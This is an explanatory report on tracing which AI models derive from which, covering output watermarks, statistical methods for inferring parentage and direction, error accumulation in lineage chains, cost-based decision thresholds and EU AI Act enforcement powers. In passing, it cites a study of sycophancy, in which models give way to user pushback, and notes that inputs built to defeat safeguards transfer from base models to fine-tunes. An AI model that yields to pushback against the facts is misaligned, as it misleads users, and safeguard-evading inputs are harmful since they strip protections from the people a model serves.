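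Providers could mark their models' answers to help test whether a rival lab trained on them. In one kind of text watermark, a random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the model is made to choose green tokens slightly more often. A student model trained on enough of this text also chooses them more often. Zhang and colleagues cite research that detected such a mark with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text carried it. A provider could give each suspicious account its own key, keep other keys unused for comparison, and later test the rival's published model for each key's mark. A match would link the model to answers sent to a particular account, even if the lab had bought them from someone else. Rewording the answers before training would weaken the mark, so the absence of a match wouldn't rule out that the lab had used them.

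## Building the chain from pairwise links

Most tests that find two models related can't show which one derives from the other, or whether both derive from a third model, because the similarity is the same whichever model the investigator starts from. To build a derivation chain, the investigator also needs evidence of direction and a way to estimate how certain the whole chain is, given the uncertainty in each link.

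### Dates and types of file

Release dates are the simplest evidence of direction. Horwitz and colleagues checked over 400,000 documented links on Hugging Face and found that the parent had the earlier upload date in 99.73% of them. If an investigator already knows that one of two models is the other's parent, the dates nearly always show which one is the parent. They don't show that the two models are parent and child, since siblings can also have different release dates. A developer who wants to hide a link can also publish the parent after the child, or not publish it at all.

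File type also helps identify a model's parent. A quantized copy and its original are almost equally distant from every other model, so distance alone can't show which of the two is the parent. But 99.41% of quantized models on Hugging Face have no children, because developers prefer to build on the full-precision original.

The model with the most similar weights isn't always the parent. If a developer fine-tunes one model several times with slightly different settings, the siblings can be closer to each other than to their parent. But when a developer saves several versions during one training run, each version derives from the one before. Horwitz and colleagues distinguish the two patterns by checking whether models with similar weights also have similar upload dates, as they should in a single run.

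Applying these rules gave the correct parents for 79% to 85% of the models in three Hugging Face families. Without the rule about quantized models, accuracy in the Llama family fell from 80% to 37%.

### Statistics of the weights

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, looked for evidence of direction in the weights themselves. Their method, MoTHer, uses kurtosis, which measures how many extreme values a set of numbers contains:

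kurtosis = E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])²,

where w stands for the weights in a layer, μ is their mean and E denotes an average. The researchers found that kurtosis rises during general pretraining and falls during fine-tuning on a narrower task. Of a base model and its fine-tune, the one with the higher kurtosis should therefore be the parent.

MoTHer builds a tree in four steps:

1. Group the models into families by the distance between their weights.
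2. Within each family, list the distance for every possible link.
3. Add a penalty to each link whose direction disagrees with the kurtosis.
4. Find the directed tree with the smallest total.

The investigator has to know which kind of training took place, because the rule reverses if a developer continued general training, as happened with versions 1.1 to 1.5 of Stable Diffusion. With the rule reversed, MoTHer got all but one of the links between these versions right. Its one error was to make version 1.4 a child of 1.3, when the two are siblings.

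The method did well on image models that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves. It got 94% of the links right across five families of 21 models, and 79% in a deeper family of 121. It did much worse on real Hugging Face families, where Horwitz and colleagues measured accuracies of 19% for Llama, 33% for Qwen and 51% for Stable Diffusion.

Kurtosis is itself an unreliable way to tell which model in a pair is the parent. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested it on known parent-child pairs among 176 language models from 16 families. It correctly identified the parent in 74.4% of the pairs, but in only 53.3% of those in which the child came from reinforcement learning or similar training, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

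### A third model from the same family

Li and colleagues' own method adds a third model from the same family, which they call a witness. The changes that lead from a parent to two of its children usually point in unrelated directions. But the changes that lead from one child to its parent and to its sibling point partly the same way, because both include undoing the changes that produced that child.

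Suppose two child models have moved equally far from their parent in perpendicular directions. The cosine similarity between the directions from one model to the other two is 0 at the parent and 1/√2, or about 0.71, at either child. To find which of two linked models, A and B, is the parent, the investigator calculates this similarity at each one, using the directions to the other model and to the witness. The model with the lower value is probably the parent.

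With one witness, this gave the right direction in 95.3% of cases, and averaging over all available witnesses raised this to 99.4%. Most errors occurred when the child had changed much less than the witness, or when both had changed in similar ways. The test treated the parents that uploaders had declared as the true ones. Most of these were the family's base model, so the test included few long chains.

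Ruling out a shared parent is harder. A parent and child should have one low value and one high value, while siblings should have two high values. A threshold between low and high, set on other families, classified the pairs with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two kinds of pair) of 82.4%.

### Inherited fit to training tasks

These methods need the weights. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, need only the probabilities that each model assigns to a given text. Their method, TRACE-Edge, relies on the fact that fine-tuning makes a model better at predicting its training examples, and that the model's children inherit much of this improvement. It works as follows:

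1. For each task, give every model some questions with their known answers, and calculate the average log-likelihood per token of the answers. This is the loss with its sign reversed, so higher is better.
2. For every ordered pair of models, f and m, subtract f's result from m's on each task. Call the differences δ.
3. Score the possible link from f to m.
4. Find the directed tree, starting from the known base model, with the highest total score.

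The score is

s(f → m) = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δₘᵢₙ|),

where δ₁ is the largest difference, δ₂ the second largest and δₘᵢₙ the smallest. If f is the parent of m, only the task used to turn f into m should show a large rise, so the score is high. If f is a grandparent, at least two tasks show a rise, and δ₂ lowers the score. If f is a descendant of m or belongs to another branch, m does worse than f on some task, and |δₘᵢₙ| lowers the score.

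Suppose a developer trained a base model on maths to produce model A, then trained A on translation to produce model B. Neither round of training included a third task, summarisation.

| Log-likelihood | Maths | Translation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −1.5 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| A | −0.9 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| B | −1.0 | −1.1 | −2.0 |

B has lost a little of A's improvement in maths, but most of it remains. The differences give these scores:

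| Possible link | Maths | Translation | Summaries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base → A | +0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 |
| Base → B | +0.5 | +0.7 | 0 | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 |
| A → B | −0.1 | +0.7 | 0 | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 |
| B → A | +0.1 | −0.7 | 0 | 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.6 |

Three trees are possible. The correct one, a chain from the base through A to B, scores highest at 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. Making A and B both children of the base scores 0.8, and the chain from the base through B to A scores −0.4. For larger families, the standard Chu–Liu/Edmonds algorithm finds the highest-scoring tree without listing them all.

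The score can fail if one task has a much larger effect than the others. Suppose training on maths raised the log-likelihood by 1.5, training on translation raised it by 0.3, and B kept all of A's improvement. The link from the base to B would then score 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2, while the true link from A to B would score only 0.3. The highest-scoring tree would wrongly make A and B siblings. Ogawa and colleagues did see much larger rises for maths problems than for other tasks.

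The TRACE-Edge experiments used 25 trees of seven or nine models, built from three base models and seven tasks. The table shows the share of models whose parent each method identified correctly when the base model was known. The questions came either from the training examples or from similar examples that the developers hadn't used for training.

| Method | Training examples | Similar unused examples |
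|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Edge | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| TRACE-Set | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Similarity of outputs | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Making every model a child of the base | 0.32 | 0.32 |

TRACE-Set, the researchers' other method, lists the tasks on which each model beats the base and looks for a parent whose list is one task shorter. A very large gain on one task affects this method less, which may explain why it did better with the training examples.

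Much of the evidence disappears without those training examples. The researchers checked whether models still showed a rise on tasks that their ancestors had trained on. They found one in 22 of 24 cases when they used the training examples, but in only 11 when they used similar ones. The descendants had mostly inherited a fit to particular examples rather than a general skill. This limits the method's use against an uncooperative developer. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) similarly criticises an earlier method, Neural Lineage, because it needs the fine-tuning data, which someone hiding a model's origin is unlikely to disclose.

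TRACE-Edge also assumes that the investigator knows the base model and every fine-tuning task, and has every model in the tree. It can't represent merges. Because the method has to give every model a parent, it would attach B directly to the base if A were missing from the example, and only the low score of 0.2 would suggest an error.

An investigator who has the weights should compare those instead. On the same 25 trees, joining the models with the closest weights found every link but not its direction. If the base model is known, the directions are too, because every link points away from it. The families in this test were small, complete and trained with uniform settings, and the Hugging Face results show that real families are harder.

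### Trees without a direction

In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) applied a method from genetics to 111 open and 45 closed models. They gave each model the same short passages to continue and measured how often each pair of models continued them in the same way. They then arranged the models into a tree with neighbour joining, an algorithm biologists use to draw family trees of species.

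The result shows which models are close to one another, but not which came first. Biologists usually compare living species whose common ancestors are extinct, so the algorithm puts every species at the tip of a branch. Mistral 7B also ends up at a tip, although it is the ancestor of several other models in the tree.

An undirected tree with five models at its tips has seven branches, and the common ancestor, or root, could be on any of them. When Yax and colleagues used software to root a tree of five Mistral descendants, the root was correct with passages about maths but wrong with passages of code, so they left their other trees undirected. *LLM DNA* (2025) also builds a tree from the similarity of models' behaviour, but places the root at the midpoint. This assumes that models change at similar rates, but the paper's tree suggests that Qwen and Gemma have changed faster than Llama.

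Two models can be close together in such a tree without either deriving from the other. OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models appear near each other, which Yax and colleagues attribute to similar training data from Common Crawl. An investigator who treated every branch as a derivation link would falsely connect these families.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose that each choice of parent is right 74% of the time and that the errors are independent. The chance that a chain of three links is entirely right is

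0.74³ ≈ 0.41, or 41%.

If each link is 95% certain, a chain of four links has only a 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% chance of being right. To be 95% sure of all four links, an investigator would need to be almost 99% sure of each. Horwitz and colleagues found even longer chains on Hugging Face, where over 5% of language models are at least five links from their base model.

One mistake can affect many links, so errors in the links are not independent. A missing model leaves all its children without their true parent. A copied configuration file can make the same wrong parent appear in several records. Choosing the wrong base model can reverse every link between it and the true base.

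Ogawa and colleagues had to estimate the base model of each of 25 trees instead of being told it. Using the training examples, they chose the wrong base model for three trees, all of them deep. Using similar examples that were not in the training data, they chose wrongly for all five deep trees and all five trees in which every task was a kind of summarisation, but for none of the other 15.

Correlation between links can make a chain more or less likely to be right than multiplying the links' probabilities suggests. If each of three links is 74% certain, the chain's probability could be anywhere from 22%, if the errors never coincide, to 74%, if they always do. For four links at 95%, the range is only 80% to 95%. Multiplying therefore gives a fairly good estimate when the links are strong, but only a rough one when they are weak.

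TRACE-Edge's results suggest that errors can also be spread more evenly across trees than by chance. If errors were independent, its average accuracy would have made about four of the 25 trees entirely correct. But the standard deviation of accuracy between trees was only 0.084, so at most two can have been entirely correct. Most trees must have contained one or two wrong parents.

An investigator who only wants to know the base model can often avoid this accumulation by comparing candidate base models directly with the deployed model, because weight comparisons can detect a grandparent as well as a parent. An investigator who mistakes a grandparent for a parent will still trace the model to the same base, but will miss the developer of the model in between, whose licence or training data may matter.

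### False links between families

A single false link can join two whole families if a program treats all connected models as related. Suppose that an investigator compares the 147 members of IBM's Granite family with an unrelated family of 100. This makes 14,700 pairs. Even if a test wrongly flags only one unrelated pair in 10,000, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false link is

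1 − 0.9999¹⁴⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 77%.

That one link would make the program count all 14,700 pairs as related. An investigator can guard against this by joining two families only if many of the pairs between them match. If one fine-tune matches the Granite family but its declared parent and siblings don't, either the match or the declared parent is probably wrong.

The same precaution applies to tree-building algorithms, because they connect every model they are given. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen separate the families first for this reason, but they told their program how many families to expect, which an investigator usually won't know. Including a single model from another family may have little effect on the rest of the tree. When Li and colleagues added one model from the Llama 3 family to the Mistral family, or the reverse, their method still found the right base model in all 22 trials. They didn't test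 whether it could detect that the added model didn't belong.

True links also connect families that have no common ancestor. In the network that Wei and colleagues built from declared parents, the largest connected group contains 299,490 models, or 43.7% of the total. It includes BERT, GPT-2 and Qwen1.5, each from a different company. A model with several parents can create such a connection. Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B, for example, connects Google's SigLIP 2 to Alibaba's Qwen2.5, though neither derives from the other. To find a model's ancestors, an investigator should start at that model and follow links only from child to parent.

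### Recording an uncertain chain

Each link in the graph should have a probability, because showing only the most likely parent of each model hides the uncertainty. Each link should also include the evidence for it: the method, the exact files compared, the date and the result. To turn a raw score into a probability, the investigator has to check how often links with similar scores turn out to be true. A TRACE-Edge score of 0.6, for instance, doesn't mean the link has a 60% chance of being true.

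If several candidates could be the parent, the graph should keep them all. A record for a fine-tuned model might look like this:

| Possible parent | Probability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | Matching weights; direction supported by three witnesses |
| Model B | 0.30 | Matching weights; earlier upload date; may be a sibling |
| Unknown | 0.10 | Some models in the family are no longer available |

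Suppose that A and B each have a 95% probability of descending from Llama 3.1. The probability that the fine-tuned model descends from Llama 3.1 through one of them is then

0.60 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86.

An investigator who kept only A would count only 0.57 of this. The investigator can therefore be much more certain of the base than of the parent. Qiu and colleagues' method suits this kind of record because it returns a set of possible ancestors, but its 95% confidence level applies to the whole set, not to each member.

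A merged model derives from all of its parents, so the record has to show whether several listed parents are alternatives or contributed together. Wei and colleagues' network contains 14,455 merged models. Ajibode and colleagues kept only the most downloaded parent of each merge so that no merge would count more than once in their statistics, but doing this when tracing a defect or a licence loses true links.

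A record can also include each parent's share of a merged model. Bin Adil and Aamir sample the same positions in every model's weights. Most merging methods approximately average the parents' weights, so the merged model's sample combines its parents' samples in the same proportions. If one weight is 0.10 in the first parent, 0.30 in the second and 0.25 in the merged model, the second parent's share is 75%. One weight could match by chance, so the investigator needs a mixture that fits many positions.

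A parent that contributed only a small share of a merged model can be easy to miss. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen averaged pairs of unrelated image models and fine-tuned the results. One group of the resulting models had a cosine similarity of 0.976 with the first parent, 0.192 with the second and −0.001 with a model that wasn't a parent. The researchers identified both parents of every merge, but a similarity threshold of 0.5 would have excluded this group's second parent.

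Finally, the graph needs a way to represent unidentified ancestors. Of the 33,870 source models in Horwitz and colleagues' data, 1,612 were no longer on Hugging Face. The records of 3,038 models still pointed to one of these, a deleted copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the researchers put it back into their graph by hand. An investigator can likewise add a placeholder, such as "unknown parent of A and B", when two models appear to be siblings but no candidate fits as their parent. The placeholder links the two models without implying that either derives from the other or was trained from scratch. If the missing model later turns up, the investigator can test it against both and update the links.

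## Choosing what to do about an uncertain link

An investigation often ends with a probability, such as a 60% chance that a company's model derives from Qwen. Somebody then has to decide whether to question the company, correct a public record, stop sales of the model or do nothing. A 60% chance can justify questioning the company but not stopping sales, because questioning a company by mistake does far less harm than stopping its sales by mistake.

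### What each error costs

A false link mostly harms the accused developer, who may lose a contract, a place in a public programme or the trust of customers. The European Commission can also fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

A missed link harms people who may never hear of it, such as the users of a model with an unrepaired defect or a licensor whose terms nobody follows. Ogawa and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that inputs designed to defeat a fine-tuned model's safeguards worked better when they were developed on its base model than on unrelated models. Weaknesses pass only from parent to child, so a regulator who gets the direction of the link wrong will warn the wrong developer. Hidden harmful behaviour is also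 harder to find when the base is unknown, because a detection method that Ogawa and colleagues cite works less well without the base model's weights.

Models inherit behavior only partially, however. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) found that models trained from the same base gave way to user pushback on different questions, depending on their later training. A late checkpoint from a model's own training predicted most of its pattern, a model trained from the same base by another route predicted far less, and the base predicted least. For five models that went straight from the base to reinforcement learning, the share the base predicted ranged from 0.33 to 0.94. A derivation link is therefore a good reason to test a descendant for a known defect, but it doesn't prove that the descendant has it.

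False links can also hide a defect. Suppose that 40% of a faulty base model's descendants have some weakness, compared with 10% of other models. If 39% of the links in a regulator's records are false, only about 28% of the supposed descendants will have the weakness (0.61 × 40% + 0.39 × 10%), and the base model will look safer than it is.

Rentsch, Harron and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of linkage quality on inferences drawn from analyses using data*, matched HIV test records in rural Tanzania to a population register, and knew the right match for 405 people. With the correct matches, people diagnosed at a clinic registered for care at about five times the rate of people diagnosed in a village survey. When the matching program accepted every best match, 39% of its links were false and the ratio fell to 2.8.

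### A threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that the link is true, F the cost of acting on a false link and M the cost of failing to act on a true one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is therefore better if

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M).

Suppose that missing a link does 20 units of harm, and that having to answer an unnecessary information request does 1 unit of harm to an innocent developer. Sending a request is then worthwhile if the probability of a link is above 1/21, or about 5%. At exactly that probability, a regulator would send 20 unnecessary requests for each one that uncovered a link, so the requests would do as much harm as they prevented. If wrongly disqualifying a developer from a public programme does 180 units of harm, the threshold for disqualification is 180/200, or 90%. At that probability,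 nine out of ten disqualifications would be right and prevent 180 units of harm in total, while the tenth would be wrong and do 180 units of harm.

Courts reason in much the same way, according to *The logical structure of expert evidence in court* (2024). A court accepts a claim if its probability, given the evidence, is above some threshold, although judges seldom put this in numbers. A threshold of 50% implies that accepting a false claim is as bad as rejecting a true one.

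The Tanzanian results show how much the choice of costs matters. Rentsch and colleagues counted the errors at four match-score thresholds. The last two columns apply the illustrative costs above to their counts.

| Score required | True links found | False links | Missed links | Total cost, information requests | Total cost, disqualifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 248 | 157 | 157 | 3,297 | 31,400 |
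| Low | 233 | 126 | 172 | 3,566 | 26,120 |
| Medium | 175 | 60 | 230 | 4,660 | 15,400 |
| High | 95 | 11 | 310 | 6,211 | 8,180 |

For information requests, the loosest setting gives the lowest loss, even though it gets 157 links wrong. For disqualifications, the strictest setting gives about a quarter of the loss of the loosest. But ignoring all 405 links would give a loss of 8,100 units, slightly less than the strictest setting, because only 89.6% of the links that setting accepts are true, which is below the break-even point of 90%.

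The rule works with odds too, which is convenient when an expert reports a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio × prior odds > F / M.

If a candidate is one of 20 equally likely parents, the prior odds are 1 to 19. An information request then requires a likelihood ratio of only about 1, so a regulator could send one to the developer before running any test. Disqualification requires a ratio of 171.

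### Where the rule is weak

Nobody can measure these costs precisely, and the parties will disagree about them, but they can check whether the disagreement affects the decision. If the cost of a wrongful disqualification could be anywhere from 60 to 540, rather than exactly 180, the threshold could be anywhere from 75% to 96%. A developer with a 60% probability of having used a forbidden base should stay in the programme across this whole range, and one with a 98% probability should leave it. The decision depends on whose estimate is right only when the probability is between 75% and 96%.

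The benefit of acting is also uncertain. If a defect passes to only half of a base model's descendants, the expected loss from missing a link falls from 20 to 10, and the probability of a link needed to justify a request rises from 5% to 9%. The same happens if only half of requests get a truthful answer. When testing a model directly for the defect is cheap, a regulator may not need to establish the link before ordering a repair.

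The losses also fall on different people. A licensor that accuses a rival might gain 20 units if it is right and lose 5 if it is wrong, so on average it gains by accusing whenever the probability that it is right is above 20%. That calculation leaves out the rival's loss of 180 units. This is a reason to let an independent body decide, or to make accusers pay for false accusations.

Some people will reject the whole calculation because they think punishing an innocent developer is wrong in itself, not just a harm to be weighed against others. They could set a fixed limit on false links, as Fellegi and Sunter did, and minimize missed links within that limit. This avoids having to quantify how bad a false accusation is, but somebody still has to choose the limit.

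Developers change their behaviour in response to enforcement. Suppose declaring a foreign base costs a developer 10 units and the penalty for concealing it is 25. If investigators catch 30% of concealed links, the expected penalty is 7.5, so concealing costs less than declaring. If they catch 50%, the expected penalty is 12.5, and declaring costs less. A missed link therefore also encourages other developers to conceal theirs. False accusations weaken the incentive to declare too. If investigators catch 50% of concealed links but honest developers have a 15% chance of paying the same penalty, declaring reduces the expected penalty by only 25 × (0.50 − 0.15) = 8.75, which is less than the 10 units it costs.

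The formula also compares an action only with doing nothing. At a probability of 92%, disqualification has an expected loss of 0.08 × 180 = 14.4 units, against 18.4 for inaction, so it passes the test. But if requesting training records would settle the question with a loss of 1 unit, sending the request first is much better than either. A regulator should skip the request only if the delay would do serious harm.

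### Measures and the powers behind them

The EU now has the widest set of relevant legal powers, which the Commission exercises through its AI Office. The table ranks possible measures by how much they would harm an innocent developer, using illustrative figures and again counting a missed link as 20 units of harm. The law contains no such percentages.

| Measure | Cost if the link is false | Threshold | Power under the AI Act |
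|---|---|---|---|
| Informal query | 0.2 | 1% | Structured dialogue |
| Demand for records | 1 | 5% | Article 91 |
| Supervised access to weights | 5 | 20% | Article 92 |
| Correction of a label or summary | 20 | 50% | Article 93, if the summary breaches the Act |
| Suspension | 60 | 75% | Article 93, or interim measures |
| Withdrawal from the market | 180 | 90% | Article 93 |

The AI Office normally starts by talking to the provider. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls such dialogues a first tool of choice and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

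*Article 91* lets the European Commission demand the documentation that the Act already requires and any other information needed to assess compliance. It could therefore ask for early checkpoints or the name of a base model. The request has to state its purpose and legal basis, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company that falsely denied a link in its answer would risk a fine, which Huawei did not when it made its public statement about Pangu.

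If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board, a body of national representatives. The European Commission's *Article 92* mentions access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) explicitly adds weights, internal access, and access to the machines that run the model. The Commission could therefore compare a closed model's weights with those of a suspected parent, though it would presumably need access to both models if the parent is closed too. It can also make the provider switch off logging, which would keep the provider from learning which candidate parents the examiner was testing.

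Outside experts can carry out the evaluation. The Commission must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months, before appointing one. Experts must keep what they see confidential. An expert could compare two companies' weights on a secure machine and release only the test result, so neither company would see the other's model.

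*Article 93* then allows the European Commission to request measures that bring a provider into compliance, or to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. A provider that left a base model out of its public training summary might have to add it. Suspending a model usually takes stronger evidence, but the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. These require only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence points to an infringement on first examination. This fits the decision rule, since the threshold for a suspension that does 60 units of harm falls from 75% to 10% if delay would do 540 units of harm instead of 20.

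These powers have been in force since 2 August 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* dates the start of the implementing regulation to 10 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Dozens of companies received them, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists their subjects as cybersecurity, safety and copyright, so these requests don't show how the AI Office would handle a disputed base model. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about safety incidents. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that restriction,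 withdrawal and recall were for extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Investigators can't yet use the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to ask the maker of, say, a recruitment system about the model inside it. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that amendments postponed those rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

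The powers over general-purpose models also have a gap, because they apply only to providers, and whether a company that modified a model is a provider may depend on the disputed link. A company that fine-tuned Qwen lightly would probably not count as one, so the Commission might have to approach it some other way. A licensor can't use these powers to enforce its terms and has to rely on its contract and the courts, though a company that builds on another's model can use the AI Office's new reporting channel for downstream providers.

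*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter that asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, including claims about compute. Without that capacity, the Commission could ask how much compute went into a modification but would have little means of checking whether the amount was above the one-third threshold.

### Keeping the evidence apart from the verdict

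Forensic scientists have long had to report uncertain matches, such as between a trace from a crime scene and a suspect. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI, 2016) publishes a guideline for doing so. Under the guideline, as summarised in NIST's *Communicating forensic findings*, an expert should use a likelihood ratio to assess how strongly the findings support one proposition over another, but should not give an opinion on which is true. Bozza, Taroni and Aitken (2026) likewise have the expert supply the likelihood ratio and the judge supply the prior and the context.

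The division suits derivation disputes. At a 1% false positive rate, Stemma flagged about 88% of related pairs, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 88. A laboratory could report:

"This result is about 88 times as probable if the service's model belongs to the Qwen2.5 family as it is if the two are unrelated. The test can't tell a descendant of Qwen2.5-7B from a sibling."

The regulator needs to know how many other candidates there were, whether a leaked identifier had pointed to Qwen, and how much harm a mistake would do, but the laboratory doesn't. A reader who concludes from the 1% false positive rate that there is a 1% chance of innocence commits the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability of the evidence given innocence with the probability of innocence given the evidence.

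A likelihood ratio compares two propositions, and the report has to name both. If the developer says that its model and Qwen2.5-7B share an ancestor, the ratio of 88 doesn't apply, because models with a shared ancestor would also match. For that pair of propositions, the ratio may be close to 1. The laboratory should therefore ask the developer for its explanation before choosing what to test, and list any plausible alternatives it couldn't test.

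The same calculation applies to negative results. If Stemma misses 12% of related pairs and correctly leaves 99% of unrelated pairs unflagged, a negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.12/0.99, or about 0.12. If there was an even chance that a developer had used Qwen, there would still be an 11% chance after a negative result. That is too low for any penalty but above the 5% threshold for an information request.

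Lund and Iyer (2022) object to the usual way of combining the two roles, in which the recipient multiplies their own prior odds by the expert's likelihood ratio. They argue that this doesn't follow Bayes' rule, because the ratio reflects the expert's own judgments. The recipient should instead treat the ratio as one more piece of evidence and consider how far to trust it. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that the laboratory chose unsuitable controls, in which case half of unrelated models like this one would match. For the regulator, the false positive rate is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%, which lowers the ratio from 88 to about 15. The objection is sound, but the likelihood ratio is still useful. The objection is another reason to publish the controls and code, so that readers can judge the ratio for themselves.

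Before the Commission fines a provider, the implementing regulation gives the provider at least 21 days to comment in writing on the preliminary findings. The Commission can ignore anything that arrives later. The provider also receives every document cited in the findings, with business secrets removed. A few outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full file, which matters because a weight comparison may depend on a rival's confidential model that the accused developer's own staff should not see. A public programme with a fixed timetable should also allow time for replies, since Naver's explanation came after the evaluation had ended.

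Registers of derivation links need a procedure for corrections. If a link turns out to be false, the register should keep the entry, mark it as withdrawn and give the reason. Deleting it would leave people with older copies unaware of the mistake. The register's owner should notify everyone who relied on the link and recalculate every derivation chain that includes it. The public label should also show the link's probability, since "probably derives from Qwen (85%)" does less damage if the link is false than a statement with no probability would.

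The evidence should remain testable for as long as a dispute is possible, because evidence that nobody can retest would be of little use to either side. The Commission has five years from an infringement to impose a fine, and each step in an investigation restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years. It can also reopen a closed case if the decision rested on incorrect or incomplete information.

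### Who has to prove what

Normally the accuser has to prove a link, even though the developer holds the best records. Under a French copyright bill, a court could instead presume that an AI provider had used a protected work, and the provider would have to show that it had not or that the use was lawful. Dreyfus' *How could the presumption of use of cultural content by AI providers* (2026) describes the bill as a change to the rules of evidence that creates no new property right. According to the British Copyright Council's *Rightsholders gain a significantly stronger litigation position*, developers would need full records of where their training data came from.

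The French Senate passed the bill unanimously on 8 April 2026, but the National Assembly left it off its June agenda. ActuIA's *Darcos Bill Dismissed in the Assembly* notes that rights holders must meanwhile rely on the AI Act, which requires transparency about training data but doesn't reverse the burden of proof.

A presumption helps most when outsiders have no good test, as is usually the case for training data. But an innocent developer may be unable to prove that it didn't use a dataset. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 developers used a certain archive, and that some clue, such as a model's familiarity with the archive's subject, appears in 80% of those cases and 8% of the others. A presumption based on the clue would apply to 40 developers who used the archive and 76 who didn't. If a quarter of those 76 lack the records to clear themselves, 19 innocent developers will be held liable along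 with the 40 who used the archive, or about one in three of the total.

The clue raises the probability of use from 5% to 34%. Under the illustrative costs, that is enough to justify demanding records but far too little to justify a heavy penalty. A presumption that only required developers to produce their records would therefore be easier to defend than one that decided the case when records were missing.

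Weight links are easier for an innocent developer to rebut. If an accuser names a base model, the developer can submit its own model's weights to an independent expert, who compares them with the base model's. The comparison can answer that accusation, though it won't prove that the developer trained from scratch.

### Unequal error rates

Anyone can download an open-weight model and compare it with thousands of others, while testing a closed model requires paid queries or legal powers. Developers who publish their weights are therefore easier to catch when they hide what a model derives from, but they are also easier to accuse falsely.

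Suppose there are 100 open-weight developers and 100 closed ones, and ten in each group conceal a base model. Investigators use a test that finds 90% of concealed links and wrongly flags 1% of innocent developers. They test all the open-weight developers but only 20 of the closed ones, chosen at random.

| | Open-weight | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed links found | 9 | 1.8 |
| Concealed links missed | 1 | 8.2 |
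| Innocent developers flagged | 0.9 | 0.18 |

A newspaper that counted the findings would report that open-weight developers conceal their sources five times as often as other developers, even though the two groups behave identically. An innocent open-weight developer is also five times as likely to be accused. If developers stop publishing weights in response, investigators lose their best evidence.

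Linkage errors can also bias health research. Doidge and Harron (2019) explain in *Reflections on modern methods* that the bias depends on how the errors are distributed between groups, as well as on how many there are. In Tanzania, people diagnosed at a clinic made up a larger share of both false and missed matches than of correct ones, and a stricter threshold reduced this imbalance without removing it. A regulator should therefore publish how many developers of each kind it tested and measure the false positive rate separately for each kind, using models whose training from scratch is well documented. Doidge and Harron warn that such controls have to be representative. A set of only open models would not give the error rate for closed services.

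Applying the same threshold to all developers doesn't remove the inequality between open and closed ones. With 20 equally likely candidates, a Stemma flag makes a link only 82% probable, so the flag alone couldn't justify disqualifying a closed developer at a 90% threshold. For an open-weight developer with the same prior, a weight comparison can raise the probability well above 99%. Lowering the threshold for closed developers would correct the imbalance, but it would also punish more innocent ones. It would be better to use the 82% probability as grounds for supervised access to the closed model's weights, which has a threshold of only 20%, and then apply the same weight comparison to both models.
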